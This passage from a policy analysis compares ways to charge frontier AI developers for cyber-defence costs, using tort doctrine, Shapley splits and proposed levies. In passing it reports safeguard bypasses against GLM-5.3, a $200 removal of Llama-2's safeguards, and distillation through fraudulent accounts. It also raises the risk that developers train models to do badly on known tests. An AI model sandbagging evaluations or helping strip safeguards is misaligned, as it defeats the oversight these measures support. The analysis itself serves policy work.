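Courts usually apply a but-for test, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's action. The leader's release alone would have made the programme necessary, and if the leader had released nothing, the follower would still have made it necessary. So the leader, the follower and the open-weight developer together created the need for the programme, but none of them is a but-for cause of it.

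Courts have dealt with similar problems. In *Summers v. Tice*, a 1948 Californian case, two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man and nobody could tell whose shot had hit him in the eye. The court made both liable for the whole injury unless one could clear himself, which worked because everyone who might have fired the shot was in court.

### Dividing the bill by market share

In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California adapted the hunters' rule to a much larger group. Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a drug meant to prevent miscarriage, and Sindell later developed a tumour. About 200 companies had made DES from the same formula, and nobody knew which one had made the pills her mother took.

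The judges voted four to three to let the case go ahead. If Sindell sued the makers of a substantial share of the drug, each would owe damages in proportion to its market share unless it could prove that it had not made the pills that harmed her. One company had already left the case by showing that it started making DES after Sindell was born. The majority expected each company to pay for roughly as much harm as its own pills had done. The dissenting judges objected that a company might have to pay a plaintiff it had very probably never injured.

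If a court splits a $9 billion cost by share of paid use, a leader with 60 percent owes $5.4 billion, a follower with 30 percent owes $2.7 billion and an open-weight developer with 10 percent owes $0.9 billion. But the court could count use by attackers instead. If the open-weight model accounts for 70 percent of that use, its developer owes $6.3 billion.

Revenue would be a particularly poor guide to who caused the cost. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cost of a long simulated attack at about $85 with two of Anthropic's closed models, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run about 70 attempts with the DeepSeek model for the price of one with Anthropic's.

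Unlike DES pills, AI models also differ in how easily they can be misused. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic used simple techniques to bypass the safeguards of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in 64 to 100 percent of attempts. The same techniques failed against Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic was testing a competitor, but so wide a gap is hard to dismiss. Market-share liability would ignore it and charge both companies the same amount for each unit of use.

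The California court rejected another theory that might seem to suit AI better. It came from a 1972 case about children injured by blasting caps. Six manufacturers made up almost the whole American industry and had left some safety work to their trade association. The judge reasoned that they jointly controlled the risk, so each might have to prove that it had not made the cap. The DES industry, with 200 companies, was too large for this theory. Frontier AI has only a few companies, and several belong to a joint safety body, but the rule would give them a reason to stop cooperating on safety.

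### Dividing it by contribution

Vermont's climate law charges companies in proportion to their emissions, and each ton adds to warming regardless of how much other companies have emitted. But a second AI model with the same abilities as the first may add much less danger than the first did.

A legislature could still choose a substitute for the ton. It might count the months each model was available in the first two years, which gives 24 for the leader, 16 for the follower and 12 for the open-weight developer. The leader would owe 24/52 of the $9 billion, or $4.15 billion, the follower $2.77 billion and the open-weight developer $2.08 billion. This method treats each model as adding new danger even in months when another was already available. It also charges the same monthly rate for a model whose developer can ban criminals as for one that anyone can run in private.

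The Shapley value, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, handles the overlap better. Each company pays the cost it would add if the companies arrived one at a time, averaged over the six possible orders. If the open-weight developer arrives first, it adds $6 billion. If the leader arrives next, it cuts the time available from 24 months to 12 and adds another $3 billion.

| Order of arrival | Leader adds | Follower adds | Open-weight developer adds |
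|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, follower, open-weight | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Leader, open-weight, follower | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Follower, leader, open-weight | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| Follower, open-weight, leader | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| Open-weight, leader, follower | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Open-weight, follower, leader | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Average, $ billion | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

In effect, all three split the $6 billion that any of them would have caused, the leader and follower split the next $1 billion, and the leader alone pays the last $2 billion.

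The method depends heavily on what would have happened if none of the three companies had released the capability. The table assumes that it would never have arrived. If a fourth company would have released it in month 14, society would have faced the $6 billion anyway, and only $3 billion remains to be divided. The leader's bill then falls from $4.5 billion to $2.5 billion, based on a guess about what a company that released nothing would have done.

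### Paying for lost time

The acceleration rule charges the leader only for making everyone hurry. With no rival less than a year behind, the leader in the example turns a two-year programme into a one-year programme and owes the extra $3 billion. The public would have had to find the other $6 billion eventually. More generally,

leader's bill = cost with the actual deadline − cost with the deadline the next rival would have set

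Since the follower is eight months behind, the leader owes $9 billion − $7 billion = $2 billion. This charge applies the but-for test to when the programme happens rather than whether it is needed, and of these charges it is the easiest to defend as a cost the leader caused.

It also rewards caution. If the leader gave defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Glasswing, but delayed the public release by six months, the deadline would move to month 18. The programme would then cost $7.5 billion, and the leader would owe only $0.5 billion.

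The weakness is that the charge almost disappears in a close race. If the follower were one month behind, the leader would owe only $250 million, although the two companies together would still have set defenders back a year. A legislature could fix this by charging them jointly for the full $3 billion and using the Shapley method to split it. With a one-month gap, the leader would owe about $1.6 billion and the follower $1.4 billion. With the original eight-month gap, they would owe $2.5 billion and $0.5 billion respectively.

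| Rule, $ billion | Leader | Follower | Open-weight developer | Nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test of the need for the programme | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Market share, by paid use | 5.40 | 2.70 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Contribution, by months available | 4.15 | 2.77 | 2.08 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 4.50 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Acceleration, charged to the leader | 2.00 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Acceleration, shared | 2.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 6 |

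### How quickly rivals catch up

The gaps in the example are probably too long for 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on December 3 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched a score that a public closed model had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. In May, Epoch AI estimated the average gap in general capability at four months.

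The gap seems to be longer for cyberattacks. In mid-2026 AISI measured it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models and found a gap of six to seven months. General scores can be misleading. Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, was 95 days behind at release on Raschka's general measure. But *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that it scored 32.2 percent on a test of cyberattack ability, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent.

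The measured gap also depends on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found that open models trailed by eight to ten months when the questions were private and by four to six months when they were public. Developers may be training, deliberately or not, on material close to the public questions.

At the example's $250 million a month, a leader four months ahead would owe $1 billion for acceleration, and one ten months ahead would owe $2.5 billion. Lawyers would therefore have reason to dispute the choice of benchmark. Both leads are measured against open-weight models, but the next closed rival may be only weeks behind. That shorter gap is the relevant one if criminals can get past closed models' safeguards; otherwise, the open-weight release matters most.

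### Copying the leader

Some companies catch up by distillation, training a weaker model on a stronger model's outputs. Developers routinely distil their own models, but Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. By September, Anthropic was blaming seven Chinese labs and had traced 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba operation, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026).

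The American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) and described copying as the core of the companies' development strategy. The agencies concluded that copying significantly shortened development, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the public disclosures do not measure its role in China's AI sector as a whole.

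The number of months saved could matter a great deal. Suppose instead that the closed models' safeguards hold and attackers strike as soon as the open-weight model appears in month 12. The defences again have to be ready in a year and cost $9 billion. If copying saved the open-weight developer six months, then without it defenders would have had 18 months and paid $7.5 billion.

The extra $1.5 billion arose only because one company had a model worth copying and another was willing to copy it, so the Shapley method would charge each company half. Many people will find that unfair to the leader, which was the victim of the copying. A better rule would charge the leader only if it neglected reasonable precautions. Such precautions seem to work. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that new methods cut the data copiers collected by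 about 90 to 99 percent.

### Which model did the attacker use?

A closed developer can search its records for signs of an attack. Anthropic was able to report a largely automated espionage campaign in 2025 because the attackers had used its service. When someone runs an open-weight model on a private machine, the model's developer has no such records. Companies that monitor their users therefore produce evidence against themselves, and a court that required proof that a developer's model was used in an attack would tend to make the more careful developers pay.

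Threat reports can show broad patterns, such as the NCSC's finding that attackers often use cheap open models, but these patterns do not justify charging a particular developer for a particular hospital's costs. Even a complete record of an attacker's requests would prove only that the model helped, and the attacker might have succeeded with a different model.

The model is also only part of the attacker's equipment. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that risk increasingly depends on the whole system, including the model's tools, how freely it can act and the software that directs it. An investigator who identified the model would still have to decide how much blame belonged to whoever built the rest of the system.

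Developers who reach a capability after others can still add to the costs of defence. Lee (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Mozilla may now need to ship fixes faster, and the developer of the cheap model is responsible for some of that expense, even though other companies had similar capabilities earlier.

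### Developers who are hard to charge

The judges in *Sindell* knew that many DES makers had probably closed or were outside the jurisdiction of California's courts. Under their rule, the victim would bear the missing companies' shares of the damages. If the open-weight developer in the example is abroad and refuses to pay, the public loses between $0.9 billion and $2.08 billion, depending on the rule.

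Leaving that company out of the calculation would add $1 billion to what each of the others owes. Under the Shapley method with only two companies, the leader would owe $5.5 billion and the follower $3.5 billion. They would have the same grievance as companies under Superfund's joint and several liability.

Some open-weight developers are within reach, such as Amazon, which is American and rich. Foreign developers can also respond to risk. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). If attackers were waiting for that model, a two-week delay would be worth a little over $100 million in the example.

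A developer with little revenue is a harder problem because it is judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay the damages a court awards. A laboratory that earns $50 million a year cannot pay $2 billion in damages. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?*, proposed making developers liable for all misuse that results from publishing the weights and causes more than a set amount of damage. Such liability might deter Amazon, but a small laboratory would need rules about what it may release.

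People who modify a model can have little money. Gopal and colleagues estimated that removing the safeguards from Meta's Llama-2-70B cost about $200, compared with about $5 million for the computing to train it. If the modified model caused $100 million of damage, and neither training the model nor removing its safeguards would have been enough alone, the Shapley method would charge Meta and the modifier $50 million each. The modifier could not pay that, but Meta could, and Meta could also have foreseen that someone would remove the safeguards.

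The argument for charging the original developer is weaker when whoever modifies the model adds new abilities. *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's own description of the model, reports that GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base model and that all the improvement came from further training. Scores on tests of exploiting flaws more than doubled. If another company had done that training, it should have paid for most of the added danger.

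Timing complicates the benefits of open-weight models as well as the harm. The software platform Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, thinks systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that a hospital can't adapt as fast as a ransomware gang, which can change tactics in a week.

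A fair rule would count benefits in the same way as harms. If the leader pays only for bringing harm forward by eight months, it should get credit only for bringing benefits forward by eight months. If its model gives people who don't pay for it extra security worth $100 million a month, the credit would be $800 million, reducing the leader's acceleration bill from $2 billion to $1.2 billion.

### Blame and funding

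In a lawsuit, one company may have to pay for one victim's loss, so the court needs good evidence that the company caused it. The dissent in *Sindell* is persuasive in that setting. Legislators can impose a levy without accusing any company of causing a particular loss. They can fix each company's share in advance, publish their reasons and change the formula when the market changes.

Market share, months of availability and the Shapley value all put the leader's share between 46 and 60 percent. These estimates are close enough to set a tax, although they would diverge if attackers' use were counted instead of paid use. A legislature could hold developers responsible for the $3 billion of acceleration and decide separately whether they or taxpayers should fund the $6 billion that defenders would have needed anyway. Developers can reasonably object if a legislature justifies a levy by calling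 the whole $9 billion damage they caused.

Private tests of particular dangerous skills, repeated every few months, would show how far ahead each leader is. Developers could confidentially tell the testers when their unreleased models reached the same level, because public scores may miss earlier private results, as Raschka notes. If Anthropic's new defences against copying hold and the gap between leaders and rivals widens over the next year, copying was probably important in helping rivals keep up, though other changes in the industry could also widen the gap.

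Investigators could record which model an attacker used, how they identified it, and how often they can't tell. Utilities and hospitals could ask suppliers to quote for the same security work over one year and over two. The difference between the quotes would show the extra cost of doing the work faster, and would replace the invented figure of $3 billion.

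## What the charge should be based on

A legislature has to decide what to count before it can divide a levy among developers. New York has passed a law that charges frontier developers from January 1, 2027, but it does not settle what to count.

### New York's assessments

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* puts an office in the state's Department of Financial Services in charge of overseeing frontier developers. Only large frontier developers pay for it, and a company must meet two tests to count as one. It must have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations (a hundred trillion trillion calculations), including any later fine-tuning. It and its affiliates must also have had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the legislature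 first defined large developers by computing power, then switched to revenue to match California's law.

These developers share the office's running costs "in pro rata shares", under the section reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). Pro rata means in proportion, but the section does not specify in proportion to what. Suppose the office costs $12 million a year and three companies qualify: two AI developers with revenue of $30 billion and $10 billion, and a technology conglomerate with $360 billion. Equal shares would be $4 million each. If the office based shares on total revenue, the conglomerate would pay $10.8 million, largely because it also sells phones or advertising, and the others would pay $0.9 million and $0.3 million.

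The department can settle this by making rules, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* describes its power to do so as broad. It already bills licensed cryptocurrency companies by adding a supervisory component to a regulatory one, according to New York Codes, Rules and Regulations' *Computation of Assessment*, and might do something similar here. The companies will hardly care how the department divides sums this small, but they would care a great deal if the state used the same two words to divide $1 billion.

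The money pays only for oversight, and none of it goes to hospitals or water utilities. The office will collect reports of serious incidents, review developers' summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and publish a yearly report from 2028.

### Training compute

Faivre and Cen argue that the base of a tax, the quantity taxed, should depend on the tax's purpose. If they are right, a charge meant to change behaviour should be based on something that rises with the harm and that the company can still reduce, while a charge meant to raise money can be based on the gains. A levy for defence might have either aim.

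Training compute, the number of operations used to build a model, seems to suit the first aim. Bigger training runs have generally produced more capable models, and a developer knows the figure before release. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) points out that the EU's AI Act and a 2023 American executive order both used compute as a stand-in for risk. Auditors can also check the records that cloud companies keep of the computing they sell.

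In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. Anthropic later clarified that this includes reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and the developer's system rewards good results, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A commenter there adds that the largest Claude models may still have used more.

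A tax on each model above New York's line would therefore have missed most of what Anthropic released in 2026. New York's own charge is less prone to this problem because it falls on the company, and one model above the line is enough to trigger it. But a company that kept every model at 9 × 10^25 operations would pay nothing, regardless of its models' capabilities or its earnings. Lawmakers could lower the line to 10^25, but the charge would then cover more harmless models, and they would probably have to lower the line again as training methods improved.

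The charge could also apply to every training operation, with no threshold. At $1 million per 10^24 operations, a model trained with 9 × 10^25 would owe $90 million and one trained with 1.1 × 10^26 would owe $110 million, so developers would gain little by staying just under 10^26. But a developer could still halve its charge by learning to build the same model with half the operations, even though the model would be just as dangerous.

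Developers who cheaply build on someone else's work would pay almost no tax. For example, removing Llama 2's safeguards cost $200, so the tax on it would be trivial. A company that copied a stronger model's outputs would probably owe less than the company it copied. Faivre and Cen warn that if lawmakers taxed all training to close these gaps, ordinary businesses might stop adapting models to their own needs.

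### Revenue

Revenue is the easiest of these bases to start with, because companies already keep accounts and governments already audit them. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested a 3 percent tax on revenue from the use of models, even though it would cost his own company money.

The *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), which Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, introduced in the U.S. House on August 6, would use a similar rate. Large AI companies would pay 2 percent of the value of the tokens they sell or 3 percent of their AI revenue, whichever is higher, and the rates would rise if unemployment went above 5 percent. A company with $12 billion of AI revenue, including $10 billion from tokens, would owe $360 million, because 3 percent of its AI revenue is more than the $200 million token tax.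 The token tax would be higher only if the tokens were valued at more than one and a half times the company's AI revenue, which could happen if the law valued tokens at list price and the company sold cheap unlimited subscriptions.

It is hard to decide which revenue comes from AI. If a firm adds a chatbot to its office software and raises the subscription from $20 to $25, the AI revenue might be $5, $25, or nothing if the firm claims the price rise was for storage. Faivre and Cen suggest taxing firms that market themselves as selling AI, which would also discourage exaggerated advertising.

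A foreign developer could still move its profits to a low-tax country, but it can't easily move its customers. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), a modelling study, found that taxes on AI revenue therefore capture much more of the industry's surplus than ordinary corporate tax, which captures almost none. That finding is about collecting money, and revenue is a poor measure of danger. Under a revenue levy, a firm that doubled its sales to accountants would owe twice as much, but it would owe nothing on a dangerous model it kept for internal use, even if its security were so bad that someone was likely to steal the model.

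A charge based on revenue also misses models that developers give away. Under Casar's bill, a company that deploys an open-weight model pays the tax if it uses the model to cut workforce costs (Rep. Greg Casar's office, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). That rule makes sense for a tax about jobs, but a tax to fund defence would fall on the wrong party if it used the same rule. A security firm that replaced analysts with a downloaded model could owe money, while a ransomware gang running the same model would not.

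### Tokens

Irwin and colleagues propose a surcharge on the tokens a model processes for a customer. At a rate of 10 percent, a company that billed $1 would owe 10 cents. They would tax only final use, so a chatbot one business sells to another would be exempt. They would collect the tax in the customer's country instead of the developer's.

Tokens are an awkward unit to charge by because models divide text differently, and the same sentence can take more tokens in one language than in another. A fixed charge per token would therefore cost hospitals in some countries more for the same work. Irwin and colleagues would set separate rates to correct for this.

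Only the developer can see everything its model generates, including reasoning hidden from the customer, so it could report too few tokens to the tax office. Irwin and colleagues propose that cloud companies check the count from outside. If that failed, the tax office would assume a typical number of tokens per request for that kind of model, an idea borrowed from Norway. A million requests to a model that normally uses 2,000 tokens each would be charged as two billion tokens. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the system from the inside. The first two methods don't work reliably yet, so for now the tax office would have to rely on these inspections.

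This matters less if the tax is a percentage of the bill, because the invoice shows what the customer paid. But then the token tax is close to an ordinary sales tax. Casar has argued in The American Prospect for counting computing power as well as tokens, so that companies can't shrink their tax bills by changing how they count tokens.

Companies that run open-weight models on their own machines don't bill anyone for tokens. According to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act (HB 10044) was introduced* (2026), Casar's tax would cover firms that sell access to a model as well as those that develop one. That should include some companies that host open models for a fee. For people who host their own models, Irwin and colleagues suggest research into an international register of advanced chips.

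Even a token tax that worked perfectly would barely affect attackers. A 10 percent tax would add about $17 to a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run in AISI's hardest test. A security firm that scanned software all day would pay far more than an attacker who broke into one hospital.

### Shares in the company

Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced on June 18, 2026 according to FastDemocracy's *S 4825* (2026), would take half of each large AI company through a one-time tax paid in the company's own shares. It would cover companies with at least $200 million a year in receipts from AI services, AI data centres and computing, or advanced robotics. Companies with other businesses would have to separate them within 90 days, which would avoid having to decide how much of the revenue from a product such as office software with a built-in chatbot comes from AI.

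Shares are easy to count, and the bill tries to stop companies escaping the charge by moving their headquarters abroad. However, a small company would have a very strong incentive to keep its receipts below $200 million, because at that point it would go from owing nothing to owing half its shares.

A share price measures risk little better than revenue does, since investors pay for expected profit. Careful and careless companies would give up the same fraction of their shares, and a company's later conduct would not change what it had paid. The votes attached to the shares might do more to limit risk, because a seven-member commission, including one expert in AI safety, could use them to block decisions that would harm the public, perhaps including a dangerous release. But the commission would also have to look after the fund's finances, and it might be reluctant to block a release when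 half the profit would belong to the public.

The fund would be worth about $7 trillion at the valuations Sanders uses, and would pay out 5 percent, or $350 billion, a year. If a disaster caused by AI halved the companies' value, the payout would drop to $175 billion. That is a serious flaw in funding defence this way, because the money would shrink just when hospitals needed more of it.

### Electricity

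Virginia has taxed data centres' electricity since July 2026. The Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) sets the rate at 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour for two years. The Uptime Institute estimates that a site with a maximum load of 100 megawatts, running at 90 percent of that load, would owe about $8.7 million a year. The state keeps up to $600 million a year and refunds any excess to operators in proportion to what they paid.

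Electricity use can be measured most reliably because it is metered, but meters don't record what the power was used for. Virginia taxes a data centre that streams films at the same rate as one that trains frontier models. The bill goes to whoever holds the electricity account, often a landlord rather than the developer. A developer can also avoid a state's charge by training its next model in another state.

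These terms are reasonable for a tax meant to address strain on the grid, since a kilowatt-hour adds much the same load whatever it powers, but they have very little to do with how much a model helps an attacker.

### Tested capability

A government could instead test what each model can do and base the charge on the results. None of the bills described here would do this. Faivre and Cen come closest, suggesting that companies pay less tax if their models do well on agreed measures of safety, fairness or privacy.

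For cyberattacks, a simple score might be

danger score = share of test attacks completed with safeguards off × share of attempts that get past the safeguards

The first part measures how much harm the model could do, and the second measures how easily someone could get it to do that harm. For an open-weight model the second is close to 100 percent, because users can remove the safeguards. A developer can lower its score by improving its safeguards, which would not reduce the charge under any of the other bases. A model gets no discount for being cheap to train or free to download.

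Keeping the tests useful would be hard. GPT-6.2 Astra already beats AISI's hardest test, so a model twice as good would get the same score. Developers might also train models to do badly on known tests. Faivre and Cen worry that a firm could pass the formal test while leaving the real risk much as it was. If developers do their own testing, charging them for every danger they find would give them a reason to stop looking.

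Kaplan discusses pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins and doesn't require choosing particular tasks. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed using it to set limits that companies would not cross until they could monitor their models better. It would be a bad basis for a tax, because it doesn't reflect anything a model learns afterwards. The tax would be the same for GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which share a base model, although GLM-5.3 is far better at exploiting flaws.

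### Where the money would go

| Charge | What it counts | What the money is for |
|---|---|---|
| New York's assessments | Not specified | The state's new oversight office |
| Virginia's tax | Data centres' electricity | The state's general budget |
| Casar's bill | Token value or AI revenue | Public jobs in housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care |
| Sanders's bill | Half of the company's shares | Payments to Americans, health care, education and housing |
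| Irwin and colleagues' token tax | Tokens sold for final use | Making up for taxes lost when AI replaces workers |

None of these plans reserves any money for defence. Casar's jobs programme would give states and cities grants to modernise infrastructure, which might pay for some security work at a water utility. Otherwise, supporters of resilience would have to adopt the charge base from one of these plans and write their own spending rules.

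### How bank insurance charges for risk

American bank regulators have spent decades on a similar problem. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) protects depositors when a bank fails, with money it collects from banks beforehand. Until 1993 all banks paid the same rate on their deposits, so a reckless bank owed no more than a careful one of the same size. Now, roughly,

bank's bill = (assets − equity) × rate for risk

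The FDIC charges each bank a percentage of what it owes to depositors and other lenders, which indicates how expensive its failure could be. The rate depends on supervisors' confidential ratings and on financial measures such as capital and bad loans. If two banks each owe $100 billion, one charged 0.05 percent pays $50 million and one charged 0.20 percent pays $200 million.

For about a decade up to 2006, the law stopped the FDIC from charging well-rated banks with plenty of capital while its fund was above a target. More than nine in ten banks paid nothing, including new ones that had never paid in. An AI levy would have the same problem if nearly every developer received the top safety rating.

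The FDIC can also check its rates against a long record of bank failures, and its supervisors have a legal right to examine banks' books. Nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes, so the first rates for AI developers would be based mostly on judgment.

### One levy, three developers

Suppose a government wants to raise $1 billion from three developers. Developer A sells expensive closed models that took relatively little training. Developer B trains the largest models and sells huge numbers of tokens at low prices. Developer C publishes open-weight models and earns a little by hosting them.

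| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model's training, 10^25 operations | 9 | 36 | 5 |
| AI revenue, $ billion | 30 | 18 | 2 |
| Tokens sold, quadrillion | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Test attacks completed with safeguards off | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Attempts that get past the safeguards | 20% | 15% | 100% |
| Danger score | 18 | 12 | 70 |

Dividing the levy in proportion to each measure gives four different orders.

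| Basis, $ million | A pays | B pays | C pays | Highest to lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 180 | 720 | 100 | B, A, C |
| Revenue | 600 | 360 | 40 | A, B, C |
| Tokens | 200 | 500 | 300 | B, C, A |
| Danger score | 180 | 120 | 700 | C, A, B |

Each company would have reason to lobby for the measure that charged it least. If the government counted only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, B would pay the entire $1 billion. The danger score would put most of the bill, $700 million, on C because criminals can use its model most freely. But that is 35 percent of C's revenue, and C might close or leave the country. The score also doesn't account for how many people have downloaded a model, so C would owe the same if hardly anyone had downloaded its model.

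As in the bank formula, the charge could multiply a measure of size by a measure of risk. Using revenue times the danger score, A would pay $603 million, B $241 million and C $156 million. C's rate would be nearly 8 percent of revenue, against 2 percent for A and 1.3 percent for B. C's charge would still be too low, because its revenue doesn't reflect everyone who runs its models themselves. But this option comes closest of these to charging for danger while leaving all three able to pay, and it needs only ordinary accounts and a good set of private tests.

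It also gives A a reason to improve. If A halved the share of attempts that get past its safeguards, its bill would drop to $431 million. But because the total is fixed at $1 billion, B's bill would rise to $345 million and C's to $224 million, although neither had become more dangerous. The government could avoid that by fixing the rates in advance instead of the total. A's bill would halve to about $301 million, the others would pay the same as before, and the levy would bring in roughly $700 million.

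## How large the contribution should be

The $1 billion levy in the last example was arbitrary. There are at least four ways to work out a total. For the same three developers, which have $50 billion of AI revenue between them, the results range from $40 million to $1.5 billion a year.

### Four ways to set the total

The most direct method is to decide what defenders need and price it.

developers' total = cost of the programme × developers' share

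Suppose a government wants to give 6,000 hospitals $250,000 each and 10,000 water utilities $50,000 each for security every year, and to spend another $500 million a year on open-source maintainers and outbreak detection. The programme costs $2.5 billion a year. If the legislature decides that developers should pay 40 percent, they owe $1 billion a year. Everyone can see what the money buys, but the agencies that draw up the programme have a reason to ask for too much when someone else is paying.

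A Pigouvian tax starts from expected harm instead.

developers' total = yearly probability of a disaster × loss × developers' share

With the same 40 percent share, developers owe $40 million a year if the annual chance of a $100 billion disaster is 0.1 percent, and $400 million if it is 1 percent. Nobody can reliably tell those two probabilities apart for an event that has never happened. Even with working reactors to study, the insurers and the government study produced estimates of reactor accident risk that differed by a factor of fifty. If each accident cost $100 billion, the insurers' estimate would imply a charge of $250 million a year per reactor, and the government's $5 million.

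These estimates aren't needed if the contribution is a fixed fraction of revenue or research spending. At the 3 percent of revenue that Amodei has suggested, the three developers would owe $1.5 billion. The charge would double if their revenue doubled, whether or not hospitals needed more money.

Finally, a government could choose a target for a fund and fill it over several years, much as American banks do for deposit insurance.

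yearly charge = (target − current balance) ÷ years left + expected spending − investment income

A fund that starts empty, aims to hold $10 billion after ten years and spends $200 million a year would charge developers $1.2 billion in its first year. Once full, it would earn $300 million a year at 3 percent interest, more than it spends, so developers would pay nothing. This approach works for a rare disaster but works badly for routine defence, because hospitals need most of the money while the fund is still filling. Someone also has to choose the target, probably by guessing the size of the disaster.

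| Method | Assumption | Developers pay, $ million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Programme cost | 40% of $2.5 billion | 1,000 |
| Expected harm, low estimate | 40% of a 0.1% chance of losing $100 billion | 40 |
| Expected harm, high estimate | 40% of a 1% chance of losing $100 billion | 400 |
| Fraction of revenue | 3% of $50 billion | 1,500 |
| Target fund | $10 billion over ten years | 1,200 at first |

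### How much defence is worth buying

The harm a developer might cause and the cost of defending against it are different quantities, so there is no reason to expect a tax on the harm to pay for the defence. A government should keep spending on defence until another dollar prevents only a dollar of loss. Suppose the chance of the $100 billion disaster is 1 percent a year, the developers are wholly responsible for it, and the government buys the most effective defences first.

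| Spent on defence, $ million | Expected loss that remains, $ million | Spending plus loss, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 600 | 700 |
| 200 | 350 | 550 |
| 300 | 220 | 520 |
| 400 | 160 | 560 |

The third $100 million spent on defences prevents $130 million of expected loss, but the fourth prevents only $60 million, so the government should stop at $300 million. A tax equal to the expected harm before anyone builds defences would raise $1 billion, more than three times what the government should spend. A tax equal to the expected harm that remains after the defences are built would raise $220 million, leaving the programme $80 million short. Either tax could still make developers careful, but the government would have to spend the surplus elsewhere or cover the shortfall.

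If the chance is really 0.1 percent, every figure in the middle column falls to a tenth of its value. The first $100 million of spending then prevents only $40 million of loss, so the government should buy none of these defences. Overestimating the probability tenfold would therefore lead the government to spend $300 million when it should spend nothing.

That is too pessimistic about defence in practice, because the same security work also stops ordinary attacks, which happen all the time. Most people will also pay more than the expected loss to avoid a catastrophe, as they do when they insure a house.

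### Trout's fee for each training run

Trout's proposal for a government indemnity programme is the most developed attempt to get usable probabilities. In an arrangement modelled on nuclear insurance, private insurers would cover the disasters they can afford to. For anything larger, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes that the government take on the liability and charge developers a compulsory fee for every large training run.

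The fee would depend on effective compute, which is the number of training operations multiplied by a factor for how efficient training methods have become. If methods were four times as efficient as in a base year, a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would count as 3.6 × 10^26. The fee would therefore cover some models that fall below New York's compute threshold, though an official estimate of the factor could miss a company's secret improvements.

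Trout gives no exact formula, but a simple version would be

fee = probability that a model of this size causes a disaster × estimated loss

For a 0.02 percent chance of a $100 billion loss, the developer pays $20 million before training. A government department, such as Homeland Security, would estimate the losses. The probabilities would come from a regular survey, perhaps yearly, of independent experts, insurers, government agencies and the developers themselves. The fee scale would stay fixed until the next survey, and a developer that skipped a survey could not train a new frontier model until it took part in a later one.

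Trout wants the fee to reward care, and criticises the fees the US government once charged nuclear plants for a similar indemnity. Those fees were a fixed multiple of a plant's maximum power, so an operator could not lower them by running the plant more safely. Trout's own sample question, about how likely a given disaster is for an AI trained with a given amount of compute, nearly repeats the mistake because it leaves out safeguards. Trout does mention individual fees, but to set them the experts would have to judge each developer's unreleased models, and most experts know very little about those models.

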